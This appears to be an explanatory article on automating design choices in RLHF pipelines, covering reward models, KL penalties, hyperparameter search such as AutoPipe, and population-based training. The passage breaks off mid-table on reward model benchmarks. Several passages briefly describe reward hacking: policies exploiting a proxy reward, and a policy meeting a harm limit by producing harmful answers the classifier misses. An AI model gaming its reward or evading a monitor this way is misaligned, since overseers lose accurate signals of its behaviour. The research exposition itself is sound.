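# Automating design choices in RLHF pipelines: reward models, judges and training settings

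## What choices go into an RLHF pipeline, and how are they made by hand?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. It is a central part of post-training, the phase in which developers turn a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. A program stands in for human judgement by scoring each answer, so the model can train on far more answers than people could read. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. Their human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

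Every RLHF pipeline requires dozens of decisions, including which data to use, what should score the model's outputs, how fast to train, and when to stop. People still make most of these decisions by hand, and often repeat them for each new task.

### One pipeline from start to finish

InstructGPT is still the easiest pipeline to follow. It began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

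The contractors then ranked answers to some 33,000 further prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt, mostly from the fine-tuned model. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, so the data was quite noisy.

From these pairs the team fitted a reward model, a language model altered so that it returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*) for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, connects such numbers to choices:

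$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *y_w* is the answer the contractor preferred, *y_l* is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, which leaves the zero point arbitrary, so the team set it by hand at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

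In the last stage the policy, meaning the language model in training, answers about 31,000 prompts over and over. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

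where π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become than it was under the frozen copy. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that drifts far enough will find answers that score well without being good. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a larger β keeps the model near its starting point and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward. Suppose an answer has become 22,000 times likelier, which is a logarithm of about 10. At β = 0.02 that costs 0.2 points of reward, and a modest gain in quality pays for it. At β = 2 it costs 20 points, which almost nothing could repay.

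Two later methods change the last stages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop (*Large Language Models*, 2026). It still has a β, which controls how close the policy stays to the starting model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning loop but samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. That average replaces the value function, an extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward.

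The reward can also come from automatic checks or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, instead of a reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses automatic checks wherever an answer is right or wrong. For mathematics, a program compares the result with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs test cases. For open-ended chat, which can't be checked this way, an LLM judge returns a score between 0 and 1. In the preceding recipe, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter model needed no reward model for reinforcement learning with checkable answers once the developers had switched to GRPO. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, combines programmed tests and an LLM grader in one reward. When its tool-using agent finishes a task, the tests inspect the final state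 of a database and the grader works through a further set of checks.

### Three kinds of choice

The decisions fall into numerical settings, choices from a list, and open-ended design.

| Stage | Numerical settings | Choices from a list | Open-ended design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | learning rate, batch size, passes over the data | base model, datasets | instructions for the people who write examples |
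| Comparisons | answers per prompt, sampling temperature | contractors or a model as the source of preferences | labelling guidelines |
| Reward | size of the reward model, size of penalties | which reward model, judge or checker | a rubric, a judge's prompt, a new checker |
| Policy optimization | β, learning rate, group size, number of steps | PPO, DPO or GRPO, and their variants | a new loss or an extra training stage |

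A configuration is one complete set of these choices. For example, *WildTrace* (2026) uses a configuration built on Olmo 3, with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ for both DPO and GRPO, and a DPO β of 5. It also uses groups of eight answers and two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.272, that cap how far a single update can move the policy.

A search can make use of the order in numerical settings, because neighbouring values usually behave alike. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, could change the reward model's learning rate by up to half with little effect. Options on a list have no such order, and there can be good arguments for more than one of them. *Olmo 3* averages its GRPO loss over all tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) in a batch, to avoid a bias related to length. *K2-Horizon* averages within each attempt first, so that a long episode cannot outweigh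 a short one. *K2-Horizon* also divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. *Olmo 3* removes this step because it inflates the weight of questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved.

Open-ended design starts without a list of options, so someone has to come up with them. In InstructGPT, early RLHF runs lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks. The team tried raising β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, up to 100 times its usual value, but the scores stayed low. The solution was outside any search over β, because it required adding a new term to the objective that mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning updates.

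### Tuning by hand

A few months before InstructGPT, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarize whole novels. They picked the KL coefficient β "in an ad-hoc way", aiming for an amount of drift they considered reasonable. Most runs used 0.02, and a few early ones used 0.01 or 0.03. They chose learning rates through sweeps (series of runs that differ in one setting), though the sweep for the largest model was very rough. They moved on from short passages to larger parts of a book when the summaries looked "good enough". Training on whole books then failed to improve the results, and the team could not say why. Its list of possible explanations included having tuned the 175-billion-parameter model only lightly because of the cost.

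InstructGPT's developers trained models at a range of β values and had people rate the answers. Ratings were best near 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2, and the final models used 0.02. For PPO's learning rate, they scanned a tenfold range on the two smaller models. Without the pretraining mix, every run above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. For the 175-billion-parameter model, they had enough compute to try only two learning rates. They then kept the checkpoints (saved states of the model) with the highest human ratings. They used update batches of 64 because these made better use of the hardware, although batches of 32 were rated slightly higher.

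The β result has not carried over well to later work. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO on school mathematics, and both *Olmo 3* and *K2-Horizon* drop the penalty, which sets β to 0, the value that did badly in 2022. The Olmo developers found that dropping it neither destabilized training nor led to over-optimization. A likely reason is that about four fifths of the prompts for their reasoning model come with an automatic check, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. If so, the right β depends on the choice of reward, and the two cannot be tuned separately.

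Settings also fail to transfer between tasks. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), researchers trained models to write mathematics items and feedback on essays, using a supervised fine-tuning learning rate twenty times higher for the essay task. For DPO on essays, they started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a β of 0.2 and two passes over the data, which led to unstable training and malformed text. Halving the learning rate and making a single pass solved the problem. *WildTrace* also uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for DPO, but with one pass and a β of 5, though the two β values may not be comparable because variants of DPO scale β differently.

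A modern open recipe is more orderly, but much of it still depends on judgement. The *Olmo 3* team swept learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and also dataset sizes for DPO. They scored the candidates on a suite of benchmarks, then tried a set of "vibe-test" questions on the best ones before deciding. The final fine-tuned reasoning model is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. Reinforcement learning runs took too long for similar sweeps, with one run of the 7-billion-parameter model taking about 15 days, later reduced to 6 by better infrastructure. So the team watched the first 500 to 1,000 steps of runs on single datasets, tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, and reused the small model's data mixture for the large one. Each shortcut assumes that the ranking of options will stay the same, whether from early steps to late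 ones, from mathematics to other subjects, or from 7 billion parameters to 32 billion. Noise makes these assumptions harder to check. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Evaluation alone used 10 to 20% of the computing budget during development.

The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model, for knowledge work, tool use, search, reasoning and instruction following, and merged them afterwards, instead of looking for one configuration that suits everything. This meant five rounds of tuning instead of one. Peak learning rates range from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ across the copies, and answers per prompt from 8 to 128.

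### Two nested loops

All of this work has the structure of one loop inside another. The inner loop trains a policy on a proxy reward, the reward actually used in training as opposed to what the designers want. The outer loop compares configurations by a selection score, the number that ranks the finished candidates. Write *c* for a configuration, *r_c* and β_c for the reward and penalty it specifies, and *S* for the selection score:

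$$\pi_c\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r_c]-\beta_c D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad c^{*}=\arg\max_{c}\;S(\pi_c)$$

In InstructGPT, PPO ran the inner loop and researchers ran the outer one. The researchers used human ratings as *S* for the reinforcement learning stage and the reward model's score as *S* for choosing among fine-tuned models. A single PPO run included 256,000 scored answers, while the researchers tried only two learning rates on the largest model in the outer loop. Automation hands the outer loop to software, which can be a search algorithm that proposes the next numbers to try or an AI agent that reads the logs and rewrites the code.

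Which settings the outer loop may change matters more than who runs it. If only the learning rate varies, *r_c* and β_c are the same for every candidate. All the runs then optimize the same training objective, so the developers can rank them by its value on fresh prompts. A poor learning rate wastes computing time or produces a weaker model.

Lambert points out that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, whereas in RLHF the designer supplies it. Changing the reward therefore changes the goal of training. Two candidates trained on different rewards become good at different things, and their training scores cannot show which is better, because a lenient judge gives higher marks than a strict one and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Choosing between them requires a separate score. Because that score also determines which answers training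 reinforces, any flaw in it can affect the choice of goal.

Training reward can be a poor selection score, as two recent recipes show. In *Olmo 3*, runs on a single domain reached higher training rewards than runs on mixed data but did no better on benchmarks overall. In *K2-Horizon*, the knowledge-work specialist's training reward, which included penalties for malformed or repeated tool calls, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. Without the penalties, the task score rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent progress came from the model learning to avoid penalties.

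The three kinds of choice do not separate tuning from choosing a goal. β is a number, but it is part of the objective, as are the reward values that developers set by hand. *K2-Horizon* gives its instruction-following specialist 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.25 for declining to answer. On such questions, a policy that maximizes expected reward should guess whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If declining earned 0.5 instead, the policy should guess only when it is more likely right than wrong. An automatic search that adjusted this value alongside the learning rate would therefore determine how often the model guesses, and its developers might never notice.

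## Can training settings be tuned automatically?

Software can tune the numerical settings of a post-training pipeline well, and in one 2026 test it matched searches that used seven to ten times the resources. The basic methods are older than today's language models. Each needs a list of settings with their allowed values, a selection score, and a rule for picking the next configuration to try. All of them are harder to use for RLHF because testing each configuration takes a full training run.

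### Random search, Bayesian optimization and early stopping

Random search, the simplest rule, draws every setting at random from its allowed values, trains and scores a model for each draw, and keeps the best configuration. The chance that at least one of *n* trials lands in the best fraction *p* of all configurations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Fifteen trials have a 79% chance of hitting the top tenth and a 54% chance of hitting the top twentieth. These chances don't depend on the number of settings, so random search works fairly well in large spaces. It also has an advantage over a regular grid when only one or two settings matter, because each random draw from a continuous range tests a new value, whereas a grid with three learning rates tests only those three however many runs it contains.

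Random search ignores the results of earlier trials. Bayesian optimization uses them to fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of any set of configurations as draws from a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, *k*(*c*, *c*′), sets how strongly the scores of two configurations correlate, and similar configurations get a high correlation. Given the scores **y** of the configurations tried so far, the prediction for a new configuration *c* has mean and variance

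$$\mu(c)=\mathbf{k}_c^{\top}(K+vI)^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad \sigma^2(c)=k(c,c)-\mathbf{k}_c^{\top}(K+vI)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_c$$

where *K* holds the kernel values among the tried configurations, **k**_c those between them and *c*, and *v* is the variance of the noise in the scores.

Suppose the only trial so far scored one standard deviation above average, and *v* is 0.25. A close neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 gets a prediction μ of 0.72, with an uncertainty σ of 0.59. A distant configuration with a correlation of 0.1 gets a prediction of 0.08, with an uncertainty of 1.00. An acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into one score. A common one is the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, where a larger κ favours exploration. At κ = 1 the neighbour scores higher, 1.31 to 1.08, but at κ = 2 the distant configuration does, 2.07 to 1.91.

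Multi-fidelity search saves money by stopping weak trials early. One version starts 16 configurations and trains each for an eighth of a full run. It continues the best eight to a quarter of a run, the best four of those to a half, and the best two to the end. The total training equals five full runs instead of 16. This works only if the ranking after an eighth of the run resembles the ranking at the end.

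### Why post-training is hard to search

Even a modest search space is too big to test in full. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (Chwa, Wu and Lu, 2026) used six small base models and eight settings with two to four allowed values each, which makes 34,992 configurations. A randomly chosen configuration took about 4.5 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), so testing them all would take roughly 157,000 GPU-hours. At larger scales, even a few trials take a lot of compute. OpenAI, for example, could test only two learning rates on its largest InstructGPT model.

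The stages also interact, so choosing the supervised fine-tuning settings that score best before running reinforcement learning may not produce the best final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. Using more than a million GPU-hours, they trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then with GRPO and automatic answer checks. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

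Repeated passes over the same examples kept raising the fine-tuning score after the final result, measured after reinforcement learning, had stopped improving. Eight passes gave a better fine-tuned model than two, but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, but the models then gained much less from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model raised its score well above the base model's, but reinforcement learning from those checkpoints led to a lower final score than starting from the base model. A search that ranked candidates by their fine-tuning score would keep choosing models that benefit less from reinforcement learning.

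GRPO's comparison within groups suggests why: a problem on which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, teaches the model nothing. Imagine one model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another that solves every problem on 30% of its attempts. The first scores 50% and has no room to improve, while the second scores 30% and can improve everywhere. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, separates the two: at *k* = 64 the first model still scores 50% and the second almost 100%. From *n* sampled answers to a problem, of which *c* are correct, the estimate is

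$$\text{Pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Kang and colleagues found that Pass@64 predicted the final result much better than the ordinary score did. When they varied the number of examples and passes, its rank correlation with the final result was 0.95 for Llama and 0.92 for a Mistral model, against 0.75 and 0.78 for the ordinary score. When they varied the choice of examples, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98, against 0.69 and 0.70. The model's loss on held-out solutions, which measures how badly it predicts them, was about as good a predictor as Pass@64 when every candidate trained on the same dataset. It cannot rank candidates trained on different datasets, because the loss then also reflects how much each dataset differs from the validation examples.

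So early signals can be useful if the search uses the right ones. It is less clear how far this applies to RLHF with a learned reward, because the experiments covered only mathematics and GRPO, and Pass@k needs answers that are clearly right or wrong. A developer could instead use the highest reward among 64 answers, but that would favour models that happen to produce answers the reward model overrates.

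### AutoPipe: learning from past runs

AutoPipe, which Chwa and colleagues built at the National University of Singapore, is designed to reduce the compute needed for trials in two ways. It reuses findings from earlier datasets about which configurations work well, and it never runs reinforcement learning during the search.

The team first trained models with 600 configurations, sampled so that each value of each setting appeared equally often, and scored the models on biomedical questions. They then used the results to train a ranker made of boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs describe the configuration and the dataset, including the length and variety of the texts and their similarity to the test questions. The ranker learns from pairs of configurations in which one beat the other. Both configurations in a pair were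 run on the same dataset, because some datasets yield higher scores than others whatever the settings.

The ranker gives every configuration a score *s*(*c*) for a new dataset before any training on it. It orders about 75% of pairs of configurations correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to find a promising region, but the ranker put the best known configuration first on only one dataset in ten.

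AutoPipe therefore runs a Bayesian search on the new dataset, with an unusual target. The Gaussian process models only the ranker's error, the difference between how good a configuration is and how good the ranker predicted it would be. If the ranker is already right, there is little left to learn. The next trial is the configuration with the highest value of

$$\alpha_t(c)=w_t\,s(c)+b_t+\mu_t(c)+\kappa_t\,\sigma_t(c)$$

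All scores are in standard deviations. The weight *w_t* falls from 1.0 to 0.7 over the search, so the search gradually relies less on past datasets and more on the new one. The offset *b_t* is the ranker's average error on the new dataset so far. The Gaussian process supplies a further correction for this configuration, μ_t, and the uncertainty of that correction, σ_t. The coefficient κ_t also shrinks, so the search explores less over time.

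A trial consists of only the first half of supervised fine-tuning. A second set of boosted trees, the early-stop predictor, estimates the ranker's error for the configuration from the logs of that half-run, including the training and validation loss, the size of the updates, and how these change over time. Five copies of the predictor, trained with different random seeds, make the estimate, and the Gaussian process gives the estimate less weight when the copies disagree.

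In an example with invented numbers, *w* = 0.9, *b* = −0.2 and κ = 1.5. Candidate A has a ranker score of 1.5, a correction of −0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Candidate B has a ranker score of 0.8, a correction of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.5.

- A: 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.85, plus 1.5 × 0.1, gives 1.00.
- B: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.62, plus 1.5 × 0.5, gives 1.37.

AutoPipe tries B even though A looks better, because B's true quality is much less certain. Suppose the predictor uses B's half-run to estimate the ranker's error at −0.5. If the errors from four earlier, equally reliable trials averaged −0.2, the new offset is (4 × −0.2 − 0.5) / 5 = −0.26. B's error is still 0.24 below this lower average, so the Gaussian process reduces B's correction to about −0.2 and its uncertainty to perhaps 0.2. B's total drops to about 0.56 while A's stays close to 1.0, so AutoPipe runs A next. After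 15 such trials, it fully trains the configuration it rates best.

### What the test found

To test transfer, Chwa and colleagues held out each of ten medical datasets in turn, trained the ranker and the predictor on the other nine, and searched on the one left out. Accuracy is averaged over twelve biomedical benchmarks, and the compute figure includes the final full training run.

| Method | Trials on the new dataset | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
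|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, given a description | none | 0.307 | 7.6 |
| One random configuration | none | 0.362 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2, also given past results | none | 0.442 | 5.6 |
| Best configuration from past datasets | none | 0.529 | 4.1 |
| AutoPipe's ranker alone | none | 0.557 | 6.4 |
| Random search | 15 full runs | 0.573 | 61.7 |
| SMAC (Bayesian optimization) | 15 full runs | 0.590 | 65.7 |
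| BOHB (Bayesian and multi-fidelity) | 15, some of them partial | 0.593 | 98.5 |
| AutoPipe | 15 half-runs of fine-tuning | 0.594 | 9.5 |
| RGPE (Bayesian, with past datasets) | 15 full runs | 0.599 | 75.6 |

AutoPipe came within half a point of the best full search with an eighth of the compute. The difference in score was not statistically significant, though with only ten datasets the test could easily have missed a small difference. AutoPipe scored significantly higher than its own ranker.

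Half-runs were much less useful without the ranker. SMAC, RGPE and TPE, another Bayesian method, scored between 0.511 and 0.539 when given predictions from half-runs instead of full results. Those scores are well above the 0.362 of a single random configuration, but below that of the ranker's first choice with no search at all. AutoPipe also scored 0.511 with the ranker removed.

GPT-5.2 did poorly largely because models trained with its suggested settings scored below 0.06 on three datasets. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so scores that low are far worse than guessing, and the models had probably stopped giving readable answers. GPT-5.2 made one suggestion per dataset and could not run anything, so the result does not apply to AI agents that tune by trial and error (covered later).

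Some of the ten datasets drew on the same question banks, and two were mixtures of others, so the held-out dataset was not always new to the ranker. To test this, the team added an eleventh dataset, built from Spanish medical residency exams that none of the others used. AutoPipe scored 0.624 on it using 1.1 GPU-hours, and RGPE with full runs scored 0.622 using 9.7. The ranker does seem to transfer to new data, at least from one medical question bank to another.

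The compute figures leave out the 600 past runs. If each took as long as the average random configuration, they used about 2,700 GPU-hours. AutoPipe saves about 56 GPU-hours per dataset compared with SMAC, which needs no past runs, so it would take nearly 50 new datasets to offset that compute. A laboratory that already keeps its logs might not need any extra runs, but a team with one task to solve would do better with SMAC or even random search.

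AutoPipe also has settings of its own that people had to choose, and a poor choice would have erased the benefit of searching. Accuracy fell from 0.594 to 0.545 when *w* was held at 1.0 throughout, and to 0.550 when *w* was allowed to fall to 0.3 instead of 0.7. Both drops are larger than AutoPipe's lead over the ranker alone. The schedule for *w* mattered much less on the Spanish exams, where scores ranged from 0.612 to 0.624, so the sensitivity may come from one or two awkward datasets.

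The AutoPipe test covered one domain and base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it used no reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO with a fixed reward rule that gave a small bonus for following the answer format and one point for exactly matching the correct answer. The search could change β, but every candidate trained on the same reward, and the selection score measured nearly the same thing as that reward. AutoPipe therefore addresses the easier half of the outer loop, in which candidates train differently but toward the same goal.

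### Settings that change during a run

All of these methods fix the settings before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the best settings can change during training because the policy produces its own training data. The data changes as the policy improves, so a learning rate that works well early on may not work well later. For this reason, Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022), in *AutoRL Survey*, expect a large portion of settings to need adjustment during training.

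The oldest example in RLHF is adaptive KL control. Instead of fixing β, the developer fixes a target *D*\* for how far the policy should drift from the starting model. After each batch, the software measures the actual drift *D* and adjusts the penalty:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D-D^{*}}{D^{*}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+Ke)$$

With a target of 6, a measured drift of 9 and *K* = 0.1, the relative error is 0.5. The rule caps it at 0.2 and multiplies it by *K*, so β rises by 2%. If the drift stays that high for 50 batches, β becomes 2.7 times as large. Because the rule adjusts β to keep the drift near the target, the developer does not have to guess a β whose effect depends on the scale of the reward.

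The developer still has to pick the target. When drift is below the target, the controller lowers β, which lets the policy drift further even if the only reward left to gain comes from mistakes in the reward model. The controller also can't be used in recipes such as *Olmo 3* and *K2-Horizon*, which drop the KL penalty.

The same idea extends to any quantity that a developer wants to keep under a limit, such as the share of harmful answers or the average length. Let *C* be the measured quantity and *d* the limit. Training maximizes the reward minus λ(*C* − *d*), and after each batch the software updates the penalty weight:

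$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big)$$

The weight λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls towards zero once it complies. If the limit is 2%, the measured rate is 5% and the step size η is 10, λ rises by 0.3 per batch. Because λ reacts late, the policy can swing back and forth around the limit. A smaller η reduces these swings but slows the response. The method is attractive because people can discuss a limit like "at most 2% harmful answers", but not a weight like "λ = 0.7". However, if a classifier measures the harm, the policy can also comply by producing harmful answers that the classifier misses.

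### Population-based training

Population-based training can adjust all the training settings at once by trial and error, whereas a KL controller adjusts a single number by a fixed rule. The method trains several copies of a model in parallel with different settings. At intervals it compares them, replaces the weights of the weak copies with those of strong ones, and randomly changes some of the weak copies' settings. DeepMind used the method for game-playing agents in the late 2010s, including one that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II.

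In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Petrenko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple adapted population-based training to language models. They trained eight copies of a Qwen3.5 model, each on four GPUs, with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The software periodically runs a validation test on each copy and compares the copies at equal computing time, since some settings make training steps much slower. A copy in the bottom quarter that trails the leader by a moderate margin keeps its weights but gets altered settings. One that trails by a larger margin gets a strong copy's weights and a random mix of both copies' settings, which are then altered further. The software alters numerical settings by multiplying or dividing them by a random factor, and it can also switch the reinforcement learning algorithm.

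The margins are there because the validation scores are noisy. The validation set for Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, had 229 items, so a single measurement of 76% has a standard error of nearly three points. A rule that always replaced the lowest scorer would therefore often discard a good copy.

The team compared this with eight independent runs, giving each method 2,112 GPU-hours on Enigmata. They tried two starting points. They had tuned the first by hand over several trial runs. The second looked plausible but was too aggressive, with a higher learning rate and looser limits on each update. The table gives test accuracy on Enigmata over the last fifth of training, averaged across the eight copies and for the copy with the best validation score.

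| Method | Tuned start: mean | Tuned start: best copy | Poor start: mean | Poor start: best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying weights, settings fixed | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The independent runs from the poor start improved at first, then deteriorated and never recovered. Copying weights alone regained about 29 of the 35 lost points, because a copy that still performed well could replace one that had deteriorated. Changing the settings regained the rest. The population ended slightly above the average hand-tuned run without manual tuning.

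From the tuned start, the gain is smaller than the gap in averages, because a developer who trains eight copies releases only one of them. The best independent run was only 0.1 points behind the best copy in the population. Xu and colleagues report larger gaps in average performance on their other three benchmarks, which cover mixed reasoning tasks, personal-assistant work and coding agents. Part of those gaps may not come from training, because the sampling temperature used in tests could also change for copies in the population but was fixed for the independent runs.

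Better settings explain only some of the benefit. On the mixed reasoning tasks, eight new runs using the average of the population's final settings beat the original hand-tuned runs but did worse than the population itself, so the copying or the changes over time must also have helped. On Enigmata, the learning rate rose early and then fell, and the number of answers per prompt tended to grow later in training. The result was large, noisy updates at the start and smaller, less noisy ones after the easy gains had been made.

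The method suits a team that was going to train several copies anyway. A team that would have trained only one needs eight times as much compute. The method also checks its selection score repeatedly during a run. Here the score was the share of tasks solved, and the final test items were not used in the decisions. If the score came from a reward model, each round of copying would spread the weights that best exploited that model.

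### How much tuning matters

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, ran the largest comparison of tuned RLHF algorithms in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They gave each of seventeen algorithms a sweep of the same size: three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one algorithm-specific setting. This took more than 3,500 runs on models with 2 billion parameters. They then measured how often a larger model preferred each tuned policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned model that the policy started from.

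Even after tuning, the algorithms performed very differently. On summaries of Reddit posts, win rates ranged from 35% for deep Q-networks, a method developed for playing video games, to 75% for GRPO, with PPO at 58%. The order of the top algorithms means little, because each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of more than three points. On a dialogue task, DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline, a simple older method, were within a point of one another. The study lists the best settings but not the results for the others, so it does not show how much performance a team would lose by skipping the sweep. For most algorithms, the best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so an even lower one might have done better.

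*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that default settings can be good enough. The team tested a new algorithm on summarization and dialogue using the defaults of TRL, a popular open-source library. Earlier users had tuned those defaults for PPO, yet the new algorithm earned a similar reward to PPO. When the team varied the KL penalty, reward did not rise or fall smoothly with drift from the reference model, which they attributed to noise between runs. Anyone searching for settings at this scale, with 1-billion-parameter models, could easily mistake a lucky run for a better setting.

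Both tasks are standard tests, though, and library defaults come from work on similar tasks. On other tasks, a default can fail badly. In the AutoPipe test, reusing the best configuration from past datasets scored 0.659 on one held-out dataset, matching the best known result, but 0.018 on another. The aggressive starting point on Enigmata also used values within a sensible range, yet it lowered the score by 35 points.

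Tuning therefore helps mostly by avoiding failures, and further gains shrink quickly after that. On the medical datasets, moving from a random configuration to the best past one added 17 points of accuracy. Fifteen full random trials added another four points, and the best Bayesian search added fewer than three more. A team with little computing power would get most of the benefit by starting from settings that worked on a similar task, watching for a breakdown, and trying a few lower learning rates.

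Changing the reward can change the best KL weight. Spangher and colleagues trained on the Reddit summaries twice, once with a learned reward model and once with a simple rule that measured word overlap with a reference summary and penalized length. Of the sixteen algorithms whose best settings they list, ten needed a different KL weight when the reward changed. Going from the rule to the reward model, the best weight rose for six algorithms, including DPO (from 0.05 to 0.30), and fell for four, so the learned reward did not always need a stronger penalty, even though it is easier to exploit. Some of these differences are surely noise, but nobody can yet predict the right penalty from the type of reward, and a team that swaps its reward model should expect to tune again.

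## Can a reward model be chosen by its benchmark score?

A benchmark score can rule out weak reward models, but it is a poor guide to which of the better ones will train the best policy. The simplest way to automate the choice is to download the model at the top of a public leaderboard. Several teams have tested this approach by training policies with different reward models and comparing the results. How well a reward model works depends partly on the policy being trained, which a leaderboard doesn't take into account.

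### What the benchmarks measure

Most reward model benchmarks report ranking accuracy, the share of examples on which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Each example has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and one or more rejected answers *y*₁⁻ to *y*_K⁻. Over *N* examples,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\,r(x_i,y_i^{+})>\max_{k}\,r(x_i,y_{i,k}^{-})\Big]$$

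where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores 50% with one rejected answer and 25% with three. The measure is cheap because the people who label the data only have to decide which answer is better, not by how much.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones. The six domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u) and ties. Questions in the ties domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The final score is the average over the domains, and the best model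 at the time reached 84.1%.

The answers in *RewardBench 2* come from people and 20 language models. During training, the reward model scores only answers from the developer's own policy, and these may be quite different from the benchmark's.

### Nine reward models and one policy

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which people judged the trained policies. They used each of nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred answer, and a lower-ranked one became the rejected answer. They then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare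 anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes.

The table lists the policies' Arena scores next to each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This accuracy is an average over five benchmarks whose answers are checked automatically.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
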